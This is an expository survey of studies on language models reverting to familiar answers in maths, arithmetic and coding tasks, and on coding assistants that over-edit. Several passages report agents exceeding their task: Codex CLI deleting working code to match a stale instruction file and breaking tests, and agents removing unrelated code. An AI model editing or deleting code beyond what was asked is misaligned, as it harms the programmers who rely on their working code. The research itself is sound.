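To separate a familiar method from a familiar answer, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had PhD students edit 279 difficult problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Each problem received a *simple* edit, after which the original method still works, and a *hard* edit, after which it doesn't. Both edits are short and both change the answer. The table shows accuracy for six of the 18 models, followed by the number of errors that equal the original's answer:

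| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Old answer, simple edit | Old answer, hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 0 of 14 errors | 9 of 60 errors |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 2 of 25 | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 1 of 34 | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 4 of 106 | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 6 of 116 | 13 of 171 |
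| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 13 of 258 | 14 of 263 |

The accuracy drop after hard edits is poor evidence of reversion, because the annotators were told to make those problems require more advanced skills. The counts of old answers are more useful. For the three reasoning models in the first rows, old answers make up 3 of 73 errors after simple edits and 24 of 198 after hard ones. If the rate after simple edits approximates chance, about 8 of those 24 would be accidents. The remaining 16 amount to a reversion rate of about 2%, while average accuracy fell by 15 points. These counts are small, so the 2% is rough, but most of the drop clearly has another cause.

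MetaMath's drop has a different cause. It solved 32% of the originals from MATH's public training set but only 5% of those from the test set. After a simple edit that didn't change the solution method, it solved 7–8% of both sets. It had presumably trained on the public problems and lost that advantage when the numbers changed. Yet only 13 of its 258 errors repeated the original problem's answer, so memorisation had inflated its score on the originals without causing much reversion on the variants.

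Two of the published examples show that counting exact matches misses some cases. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the presenters have an order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter therefore has to sit in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition correctly, but then reduced it to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. Because this is the answer to the original problem, an automatic count catches the error.

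The other original problem is to find all integers that satisfy an equation, and its only solution is 5. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest integer. In five of 20 trials, o1-mini correctly found the new solutions, 10 and 13, but gave both, as the original problem would have required. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. Those shares are far above those for exact matches in the table, though they depend on one team's judgement of very few cases.

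The researchers also put the original problem and its solution into the prompt before the hard version. With this addition, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously missed but failed 24 it had previously solved. A familiar solution in the prompt may mislead a model much as a stored one does. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got the seating problem right in only half of 20 repeated trials. The paper doesn't report how many of the changes came from this variation.

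### Reversed problems and answer anchoring

Experts have to write hard edits by hand. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) presents an automatic method for reversing problems. Suppose the original problem is to find the total cost of six pens at 4 dollars each, which is 24 dollars. The program hides one of the given numbers, such as the six, supplies the old answer as a fact, and makes the hidden number the new unknown. In the new problem, someone spent 24 dollars on pens at 4 dollars each, and the task is to find how many they bought. Gemini 3 Flash writes the new text and then solves it as a check. The program keeps the problem only if the text doesn't give the answer away and the check finds a single answer that matches the hidden number.

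Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models, with ten responses per problem. Reversal did not consistently make problems harder or easier. Qwen2.5 7B scored 59.0% on MATH-500, a selection from the MATH collection, both before and after reversal, while Gemma 3 27B rose from 16% to 44% on a 2025 competition. The average can also hide changes, because a model may fail problems it had solved and solve others it had failed.

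Sometimes a model answered the reversed problem with the original's answer, which Zhao and colleagues call *answer anchoring*. The rate was higher on older problems: 2.9% on MATH-500 and 1.4% on GSM8K, both from 2021, 1.1% on the 2024 problems from the American competition AIME, 0.4% on its 2025 problems, and 0.2% on AgentCoMa, a 2026 benchmark. Zhao and colleagues suggest that older problems have had more time to enter training data, so models are more likely to have stored their answers.

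That explanation is plausible but not the only one. The study doesn't estimate how many matches are accidental, and that number depends on the benchmark. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a wrong answer rarely matches a particular number by chance. Grade-school answers are often small, so accidental matches are more likely. Each AIME set also contained only 28 usable problems, so a single problem could account for the gap between the two years.

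A more basic problem is that the reversed text contains the old answer as a given. A model that replies "24" to the question about pens may be copying a number from the prompt without remembering anything. One comparison in the study suggests that wording matters. When the researchers added the new question after the old one instead of rewriting the problem, the rate on GSM8K rose from 1.4% to 5.7%. The models had the same training in both cases, but in the second the prompt still contained the old question. It would help to count how often models return the other numbers in a problem, or to test whether they can complete the original text from memory, as the Princeton team did with riddles.

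The strongest evidence in the study is a single response. The original problem's answer was 20, and the reversed problem's answer is −1. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, continued with "100 − |−1| = 20", and gave 20 as its answer. The objection to a negative number is sensible, but 100 − |−1| is 99. An ordinary slip is unlikely to produce exactly 20, so the model seems to have produced the number first and written a calculation to fit it. It is impossible to say whether the 20 came from the model's weights or from the prompt.

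Zhao and colleagues looked separately at problems that a model solved in the original form but failed in reverse. In only 0.7% to 3.7% of those failures, depending on the benchmark and language, did the model give the original answer. These rates are too low to support the researchers' claim that many failures on grade-school problems come from attraction to the original answer. They also found that models from the same family tend to fail on the same reversed problems, but either shared training data or shared weaknesses could explain this. They call their evidence of memorisation suggestive.

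### Arithmetic with new rules

Reversion is easier to detect when every model certainly has the familiar knowledge. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) took short calculations from GSM8K and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. In one version a plus sign means multiplication, and in others the result changes sign or the digits are reversed. The model either reads the rule in the prompt or has to work it out from up to 512 examples.

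The researchers compared the models' answers with ordinary arithmetic and allowed for answers that match by coincidence. If plus and times swap meanings, 2 + 2 is still 4, so a model that follows the new rule also gives the ordinary answer. Across all nine rules, the two answers match on about 20% of the questions, ranging from 0% when the result changes sign to 65% when the digits rotate. Ordinary answers indicate reversion only when they are more frequent than these coincidences would explain. Without a rule or any examples, models gave the ordinary answer and scored about 20%, which isn't a failure because the prompt gave no sign that the rules had changed.

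With examples, the larger Qwen2.5 models adapted but still gave ordinary answers more often than coincidence would explain. After 64 examples, Qwen2.5 14B still used ordinary arithmetic on 14.5% of the questions where doing so gives the wrong answer. GPT-5 adapted much better. Its overall accuracy rose from 20% without examples to 74% with eight and 88% with 512.

A model might treat strange examples as errors to correct, and so answer in the ordinary way. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 14B a set of 64 examples that each followed a different rule, so no single rule fit them all. The model then used ordinary arithmetic on 44.5% of the same kind of question, three times as often as with consistent examples. So it did treat the consistent examples as meaningful, even though it sometimes failed to follow them.

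Difficulty could still be the cause, because a model has to work out any new rule, whether or not it conflicts with an old one. For the rule that swaps the operators, the researchers therefore replaced the familiar signs with letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. In both versions the model has to learn what each symbol means, and the operations are equally hard to discover, but the letters have no earlier meaning in arithmetic. After eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% right with letters and 28.8% with the swapped signs. Nearly all of that gap must come from the old meaning of the signs. The comparison covers only four Qwen2.5 models, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for GPT-5.

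## How coding assistants undo or overwrite a requested change

Programmers sometimes complain that a coding assistant put back something they had changed, or changed something they wanted to keep. The complaint covers four behaviours:

- The assistant writes the usual program although the specification asks for a different one. This is reversion in the strict sense.
- It "corrects" existing code that the programmer made unusual on purpose.
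- It fixes a bug but also rewrites code that already worked, which researchers call *over-editing*.
- It obeys a written project rule that no longer matches the code.

The programmer may see similar results when an assistant writes the wrong program and when it obeys an outdated rule, but the causes differ. A stored solution is a good explanation only for the first.

### The usual program for an altered task

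An early case involves Codex, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on public code. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022) gave it 115 Python exercises from HackerRank, a practice site for programmers, and it solved 111 of them without any worked examples. One exercise asks for the sum of the elements in a set. When the researchers asked for the product instead, Codex wrote the program for the sum again. They changed 20 exercises in this way, and Codex failed 17 of the variants.

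Multiplying numbers is barely harder than adding them, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain that example. However, the figure of 17 out of 20 covers all failures, whether or not Codex returned the original program. Karmakar and D'Ambros write that it often did, but they did not count how often.

The researchers had more direct evidence that Codex had stored some of the exercises. In 88 exercises, the first sentence doesn't reveal the task, but when given only that sentence, Codex wrote a complete, accepted solution to 33 of them. The first sentence of one exercise is only about a Dr. John Wesley, who has a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that computes the average mark and reads the data in exactly the format HackerRank uses, which nobody could infer from the sentence. In one respect this is a better test than the Princeton one with riddles,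 because it shows that the model had stored the solution and not just the wording of the question. However, the researchers didn't examine whether Codex failed mainly on variants of the exercises it had stored.

Another of their examples is less convincing. Codex could program XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but failed on NAND and on XNOR, which reverses XOR's result. The XOR exercise came from a collection that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so Codex probably hadn't memorized its solution. XNOR and NAND may simply be rarer in public code.

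Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, found that InstructGPT and ChatGPT were much less sensitive than Codex to the wording of introductory problems. But they tested those two models only on reformatted problems whose correct solution hadn't changed, so the result can't show whether the models revert to a familiar solution when the correct one changes.

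Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, and had Claude Sonnet 4 swap one word at a time for up to ten steps. A typical swap replaced "max" with "min". Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote programs for the altered problems, and the researchers ran these programs on the original problems' tests. A program that passed had presumably solved the original problem. About 46% passed, so the researchers concluded that the models had reacted to the change in only 54% of cases.

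That 54% is not the share of correct answers, because models also failed the tests on roughly 8–15% of the unaltered problems, so some of the apparent reactions are ordinary failures. A pass isn't necessarily a reversion either, because Ismailov and Asanova concede that some altered problems may still be compatible with the old tests. New tests would have settled both questions, but they didn't write any.

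LeetCode gives solvers a first line of code, and the function name in it often describes the task. When the researchers replaced that name with the neutral word "solved", the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. They describe the name as an anchor that leads the model to a stored solution. But the name is also part of the prompt. If the changed task is to find a minimum but the function is still called something like `maxProfit`, the prompt contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name isn't relying on memory alone.

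The researchers also replaced ordinary words with technical jargon, but one of their main examples is flawed. The original problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. They changed "characters" to "phonemes" and later to "morphemes", and every model still split the string at the spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a full return to the known task. But renaming the units doesn't change the number of segments, so the old program is arguably still correct.

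Models can also mistake an unaltered task for a more familiar one. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on 865 programming tasks and read the programs for the 114 tasks that all six had failed. In 45 of these, they found that models had treated the task as a different kind of problem. One task was to check whether a string of square brackets contains a sequence with one matched pair inside another. All the models treated it as the standard exercise of checking whether brackets balance, and their programs returned true as soon as they found a pair inside an opening bracket. Such a program accepts `[[]`, although the outer bracket never closes.

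These tasks have no matched originals, so the classification depends on the researchers' reading of the code. They also found that many of the failed tasks were ambiguous. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how often assistants in late 2026 write the old program.

### When editing the prompt changes nothing

To a user, reversion may look like a series of edits that have no effect. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, observed this in 120 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw examples of a function's inputs and outputs and had to describe the function in English. A later version of Codex turned each description into code, which the system tested automatically. If the code failed, the student could revise the description and try again.

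In 104 submissions, Codex wrote the same incorrect code despite the student's edits. This happened on 36 of the 48 problems and to 72 of the 120 students. Of the 340 times students gave up on a problem, 70 followed this pattern. One student said that the model "just repeated the code the same" after the description was changed.

Codex sometimes repeated its code after students changed the description, even though it didn't always give one answer. It picked its tokens partly at random, and it usually wrote a different program when students resubmitted exactly the same description.

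This doesn't show that the repeated programs were stored solutions. A student may reword an unclear description without adding the missing information, and then there is no reason to expect better code. Nguyen and colleagues had checked beforehand that Codex couldn't solve the problems from the names of the functions and their inputs alone. The names are therefore unlikely to have led Codex to the right program, but they could still have led it to a familiar wrong one.

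### Code that departs from convention on purpose

An assistant that works on an existing project can also draw on the code already there. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who previously worked at OpenAI and Tesla, described agents (programs that let a model open files, edit them and run commands on its own) that seemed to misread the code of nanochat, a project he had just released. Its roughly 8,000 lines cover every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post in which Karpathy called two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, "net unhelpful" for the project.

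When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy for an example, he described training a model on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor uses its own share of the data to calculate gradients, which show how the model's weights should change. The processors then combine their gradients so that every copy of the model stays the same. The programming library PyTorch has a standard container for this, called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy instead wrote his own synchronisation routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. The models kept suggesting that he use the container.

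He blamed their memory of how people usually write such code online. "They kept thinking I'm writing normal code, and I'm not," he told Patel. He also complained that they added unnecessary error handling and used outdated functions.

This is one programmer's account, which includes no figures and doesn't make clear whether the models had read his routine. A training program that runs on eight processors and never combines the gradients is normally broken, so a model that had seen only part of the project would have had good reason to object. Recommending the container after seeing the routine would be much closer to reversion. Karpathy's remark that the models "couldn't get past that" suggests he had made his choice clear, but only a record of the sessions could confirm it.

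Andrej Karpathy's opinion of agents changed within months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. He still warned that they made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking and overcomplicated the code. He also wrote that agents sometimes changed or removed code they didn't understand well enough, even when it was unrelated to the task. Simple instructions in the project's settings hadn't stopped this.

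According to the summary in gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), Karpathy found in February 2026 that agents still couldn't improve nanochat on their own, though they were useful for well-defined tasks. The blog says they also couldn't understand why code is deliberately written in a certain way. Karpathy was more positive in another statement from early 2026, saying, with some reservations, that agents "basically didn't work before December" and basically had worked since (quoted in Willison, 2026).

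By March he had results to support this. Fortune (2026) reports that he let an agent experiment with the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements that together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Agents could evidently do useful work on this kind of code by then. But an agent that can measure the effect of every change can discard its bad ideas, including any that come from a wrong assumption about the code. It can't do that when a programmer's reason for an unusual choice doesn't show up in a measurement.

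Karpathy's complaint about outdated functions is easier to test, because code written for one version of a software library may fail with another. *GitChameleon* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems, each of which specifies the library version the code must work with. One problem requires a chart made with the library seaborn. In the specified version, the settings `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` have replaced the older `bw`, but GPT-4o-mini still used `bw`. The best models of the time solved only 48–51% of the problems.

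Most of the versions were released between 2021 and 2023, within the period covered by the models' training data, so the models had probably seen both the correct usage and the usage for other versions. The version number, like the changed word in a riddle, is a small detail that determines which familiar answer is right. However, every kind of failure lowers the success rate, including code that would be wrong in any version, so it doesn't measure reversion.

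Misra and colleagues also showed the models the error from a failed test and let them try again. Success rates rose by 11 to 34 points, depending on the model. Many models may have known the right usage but not used it on the first attempt. But the error message can also reveal the answer, as in the seaborn example, where it includes both of the correct settings.

### Changing more than the fix requires

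In the next kind of failure, the assistant makes the requested change and then keeps editing. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured this with 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks. They introduced one or two small bugs, such as a wrong comparison sign, into the published solution to each task, so they knew the smallest possible fix. Half of the functions needed only one token changed.

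One function's only bug was an off-by-one boundary, and changing a single line made all five tests pass. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. It passed the same five tests, so it would score as highly as the one-line fix if only tests counted.

To measure such excess, Zhu and colleagues compared three versions of each function: the buggy code C, the known fix G and the model's repair M. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess is then

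excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Suppose a function has 20 tokens and one of them is wrong. The known fix replaces that token, so d(G, C) = 1/20 = 0.05. A model that makes only this change has an excess of 0. Another model fixes the token but also adds 20 tokens of input checks. It makes 21 changes, and the longer version has 40 tokens, so d(M, C) = 21/40 = 0.525 and the excess is 0.475.

The researchers checked the measure against the opinions of three experienced developers, who compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of the developers found the same repair easier to review, the measure matched their choice 95% of the time. But a large excess isn't always a fault. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

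Each model received two versions of the request. One was "fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows seven models with reasoning turned on. The excess covers only repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Passed, plain request | Passed, with clause | Excess, plain request | Excess, with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 92.0% | 0.060 | 0.033 |
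| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 78.5% | 0.438 | 0.228 |

The clause reduced the excess in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the average fell from 0.195 to 0.131. The functions average about 110 tokens, so if all the excess were added code, this would be a drop from roughly 28 unnecessary tokens per function to 17. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 points. GPT-5, which had the highest excess, gained 7 points, so some of its unrequested changes had probably broken working code.

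The word "complete" in the plain request may have led to some of the additions, because it suggests that the function is unfinished. A request that only said "fix" might have produced less excess, but the comparison between the two requests is still fair because both contained "complete". With Qwen3-14B, the preservation clause lowered the excess from 0.123 to 0.074, and a stricter limit of three changed lines lowered it to 0.024, with almost no change in the pass rate.

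Neither reasoning nor greater size reliably solved the problem. Reasoning reduced the excess for some models and increased it for others. In one Qwen family, the excess rose from 0.108 in the model with 14 billion weights to 0.127 in the one with 32 billion.

### Does over-editing come from memorisation?

The study's design almost completely rules out recall of memorised solutions as the cause of the large rewrites. Zhu and colleagues made the buggy functions from the published solutions, so a model that reverted to a memorised solution would have restored the original code exactly, with zero excess.

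They may still have drawn on other familiar code. GPT-5.5 sorted the 530 working repairs with the highest excess into categories, which could overlap. It classified 63% of them as cases where the model making the repair had solved the task again in its own way instead of repairing the existing solution. These rewrites could follow the way people usually program that kind of task, but the study doesn't test this by comparing them with common solutions to similar tasks.

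The most common category, at 64%, was defensive code, meaning extra checks and fallbacks for situations the task doesn't mention. These fit almost any function, so a model can add them without recalling a stored solution. A general preference for cautious code is the simpler explanation, and later training on conversations and ratings may strengthen that preference. Karpathy's complaint about unnecessary error handling also fits this explanation.

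About 35% of the repairs changed what the function returned or did, and these come closest to undoing a programmer's choice. One function was supposed to record processor use and write each measurement on a separate line of a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but made the function write all the measurements as a single list. The tests still passed, but any program that read the file line by line could now fail.

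### Training a model to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues also tried several ways to train the habit out of a small model, Qwen3-4B, using about 4,100 buggy programs. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the smallest fix. In preference training, it saw two working repairs and learned to favour the smaller one. In reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 repairs for each program and received a score for each one. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2, and one that passed scored 0.1 minus its excess. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a broken one.

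The researchers then tested the model on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also tested it on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which it had scored 32.6% before the training.

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
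| Reinforcement | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training gave the best result on familiar bugs and by far the worst on new ones. The model had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of bug rather than to leave working code alone. Its tiny amount of unnecessary editing on new bugs is misleading, because fewer than half of its repairs worked and the figure covers only those. Reinforcement learning kept the edits small on new bugs without harming the model's general programming ability.

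On real bugs in Java, a language the training didn't include, the excess also fell, from 0.114 to 0.060, although the small model fixed only about 7% of the bugs both before and after. Training only a small set of added weights, with the original ones left unchanged, had nearly the same effect on edit size. The researchers conclude that making small edits is mostly a preference and not a new skill. The effect of the preservation clause supports this, since a model that couldn't make small edits wouldn't start doing so because of one extra clause.

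### Obeying an outdated instruction file

An agent can also overwrite a programmer's choices because it follows written instructions too closely. Many projects contain a file of instructions for agents, which Claude Code reads from `CLAUDE.md` and Codex CLI from `AGENTS.md`. For example, the file may instruct agents to report messages with `print`. If the team later switches to a more elaborate logging system but forgets to update the file, the agent's instructions will conflict with the code.

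In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. They asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature to each project. Across both agents, 90.1% of choices followed the file and only 4.2% followed the code.

A stored habit can't explain this result. In some projects the file specified `print` and the code used logging, and in others the reverse was true. The researchers balanced all 16 kinds of convention like this, so an agent that always used the more common convention would have matched the file only about half the time. Both agents followed the file far more often than that.

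Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. A programmer who saw only the result could easily mistake this for an assistant going back to its usual way of writing code.

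Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the agents receive the two sources. The instruction file arrives as part of the user's message, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a command hidden in a web page or document can't take over the agent. As a side effect, an outdated line in the instruction file outranks the code it used to describe.

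To fix this, they added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. Under this instruction, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing code, and all tests passed in every run.

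The result fits the proposed cause but doesn't prove it, because a clear instruction about which source to follow might have worked whatever the cause. A more direct test would swap how the two sources arrive, with the code in the user's message and the conventions in a tool's output.

Whether following the file was a mistake is also debatable. The agents had a written rule and no way of knowing that it was out of date. A new employee might reasonably assume that the team wanted to move to the convention in the file, though not that they should rewrite working modules while adding a feature. If a team did write a rule to replace an old convention, an agent given the added sentence would keep using the old one. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date.

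## How training makes the common answer the likely one

The coding agents that followed an outdated file got the wrong convention from their prompt. The answer "his mother" to the altered surgeon riddle can't have come from the prompt, which identifies the surgeon as the father. It must come from the model's weights, and the simplest explanation of how it got there starts with the penalty that training minimises.

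Suppose a certain passage occurs often in the training text, and the next word is A in 98% of cases and B in the other 2%. If nothing in the passage distinguishes the two cases, the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives A a probability of exactly 0.98. A program that always picks the most probable word will then write A every time, even though B followed the passage in 2% of the training cases.

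In a near variant, the altered word does distinguish the cases. A model that learned to use that word could reduce the penalty to zero, but it would gain little if the variant is rare. The gain is 0.10 per occurrence when B follows in 2% of cases, but only 0.001 when B follows in one case out of 10,000. Training therefore does little to teach this distinction directly. The model may still learn it indirectly, because the difference between a father and a mother matters in many other texts.

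### Bayes' rule for an answer

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, turned this idea into a set of predictions. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each token from the ones before it.) They describe the model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input, and rewrite that probability with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

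P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. P(output) is the prior. P(input | output), the likelihood, measures how well the input fits that output.

One of their tests uses rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 had to decode the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and it wrote "own" instead of "owl". In the cipher, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so the two differ by one letter. The following numbers are invented:

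| | "own" | "owl" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, after "a bridge of their" | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| Likelihood of "bjy" | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.0002 | 0.000019 |
| Share of the total | 91% | 9% |

The cipher text favours "owl" by 950 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 10,000 to 1, so "own" is still more than 10 times as likely as "owl".

The prior wouldn't affect a perfect decoder's answer, because "bjy" can't stand for "own" and the likelihood of "own" would be zero. It matters only because the model decodes the cipher imperfectly. If the model confused the two letters once in 100,000 cases instead of once in 1,000, "owl" would be 9.5 times as probable as "own". The account therefore predicts that models will revert most often when the usual answer is far more common than the correct one and the model is also uncertain how the input determines the answer.

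A model can easily read the word "father" in the surgeon riddle. Its uncertainty is more likely to be about whether the change is deliberate or a mistake. The same is true of the cipher, where "own" is a good guess for ordinary text but a bad one for a test where someone chose "owl" on purpose.

### Where the rule is only an analogy

Bayes' rule describes the problem that a language model is trained to solve. A system that solves this problem fairly well should behave roughly as the rule predicts, whatever happens inside it. A language model doesn't carry out the rule's multiplication, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that it does.

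A word's prior probability also depends on the context. When GPT-4 had to decode "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", it wrote "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", so its overall frequency can't explain the error. The instructions in the prompt were about ciphers, which made words about ciphers more probable. Similarly, "mother" is not an especially common reply in general, but it is very common after text resembling the surgeon riddle.

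This flexibility weakens the account, because one can explain almost any error afterwards by choosing a suitable prior. The best tests measure how common something is before examining the errors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions about people, places and other named things. It measures popularity by Wikipedia page views and compares these with the average log-probability a model gives to the tokens of a name when no question is present. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.70, where 1 would mean an identical order, so page views are a fair stand-in for a model's prior. The correct option was often less popular than the wrong ones, so a preference for popular names can lower a model's score.

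### Common tasks and common answers

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and separated the effect of how common a task is from the effect of how probable its correct answer is as text.

To study the first effect, they compared pairs of similar tasks, and for several of them they counted how often each task appears in a large public collection of web text. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it had to answer directly, without reasoning steps:

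| Common task | Accuracy | Other task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a cipher with a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82% | Sort numbers in descending order | 80% |

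The last pair is a control. Descending order is as common in the web text as ascending order, and the gap nearly disappears, whereas reverse alphabetical order is about 150 times rarer than alphabetical order. Difficulty can't explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 also decoded a shift of 3 in 76% of cases. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three shifts and below 3% on all the others.

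The counts don't perfectly match GPT-4's accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. OpenAI's training data may have had a different mix of documents, but nobody outside the company can check.

To study the second effect, the researchers kept the task the same and changed the answer. When decoding rot-13, GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary sentences right but only 13% of scrambled ones. In another test, the models counted the letters or words in lists of up to 100. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly, but also answered 30 when there were 29. Longer lists are harder to count, and large numbers also tend to be rarer in text, so the researchers compared both explanations. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with how often the correct number appears in web text, and 0.70 to 0.76 with the number's size. When the researchers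 compared common numbers with less common neighbours, keeping the average size equal, both models still did much better on the common ones.

Only some of these errors are reversions. When GPT-4 had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6. The correct result is 490.2, and the familiar formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit would have given 622.4. GPT-4 got the unfamiliar calculation wrong without falling back on the familiar one.

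The "owl" sentence is different, because the model's error is the usual wording. The researchers built a set of such sentences by replacing one word with an unlikely word of similar spelling. Both models wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and it sometimes replied with a famous quotation, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Bayes' rule predicts this too, since the answer depends only on the prior when the model can't decode the input.

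A reasoning model might avoid these problems, because part of its training rewards correct results instead of probable text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with an early version of OpenAI's o1 and found a much smaller gap between common and rare tasks. On the acronym task, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. But scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 again sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded improbable sentences better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

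The answer's probability still had a large effect. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens for improbable answers, and for second-letter acronyms, even though it solved nearly all of those acronyms. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the same preference for probable words may affect each step of the reasoning, since the reasoning is itself generated text. They also suggest that the model may favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer. They couldn't test either idea because OpenAI doesn't show o1's full reasoning.

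### Tasks with one changed condition

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the effect of familiarity in another way. In each of eleven tasks, they changed a condition that people normally take for granted. One task was addition in a different number base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did consistently worse under the changed conditions, though usually better than chance.

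A model might fail such a task because it misunderstood or ignored the new condition. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simple comprehension check for each task. For base 9, they asked for the whole number that follows a given one (for example, 30 follows 28). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the task itself.

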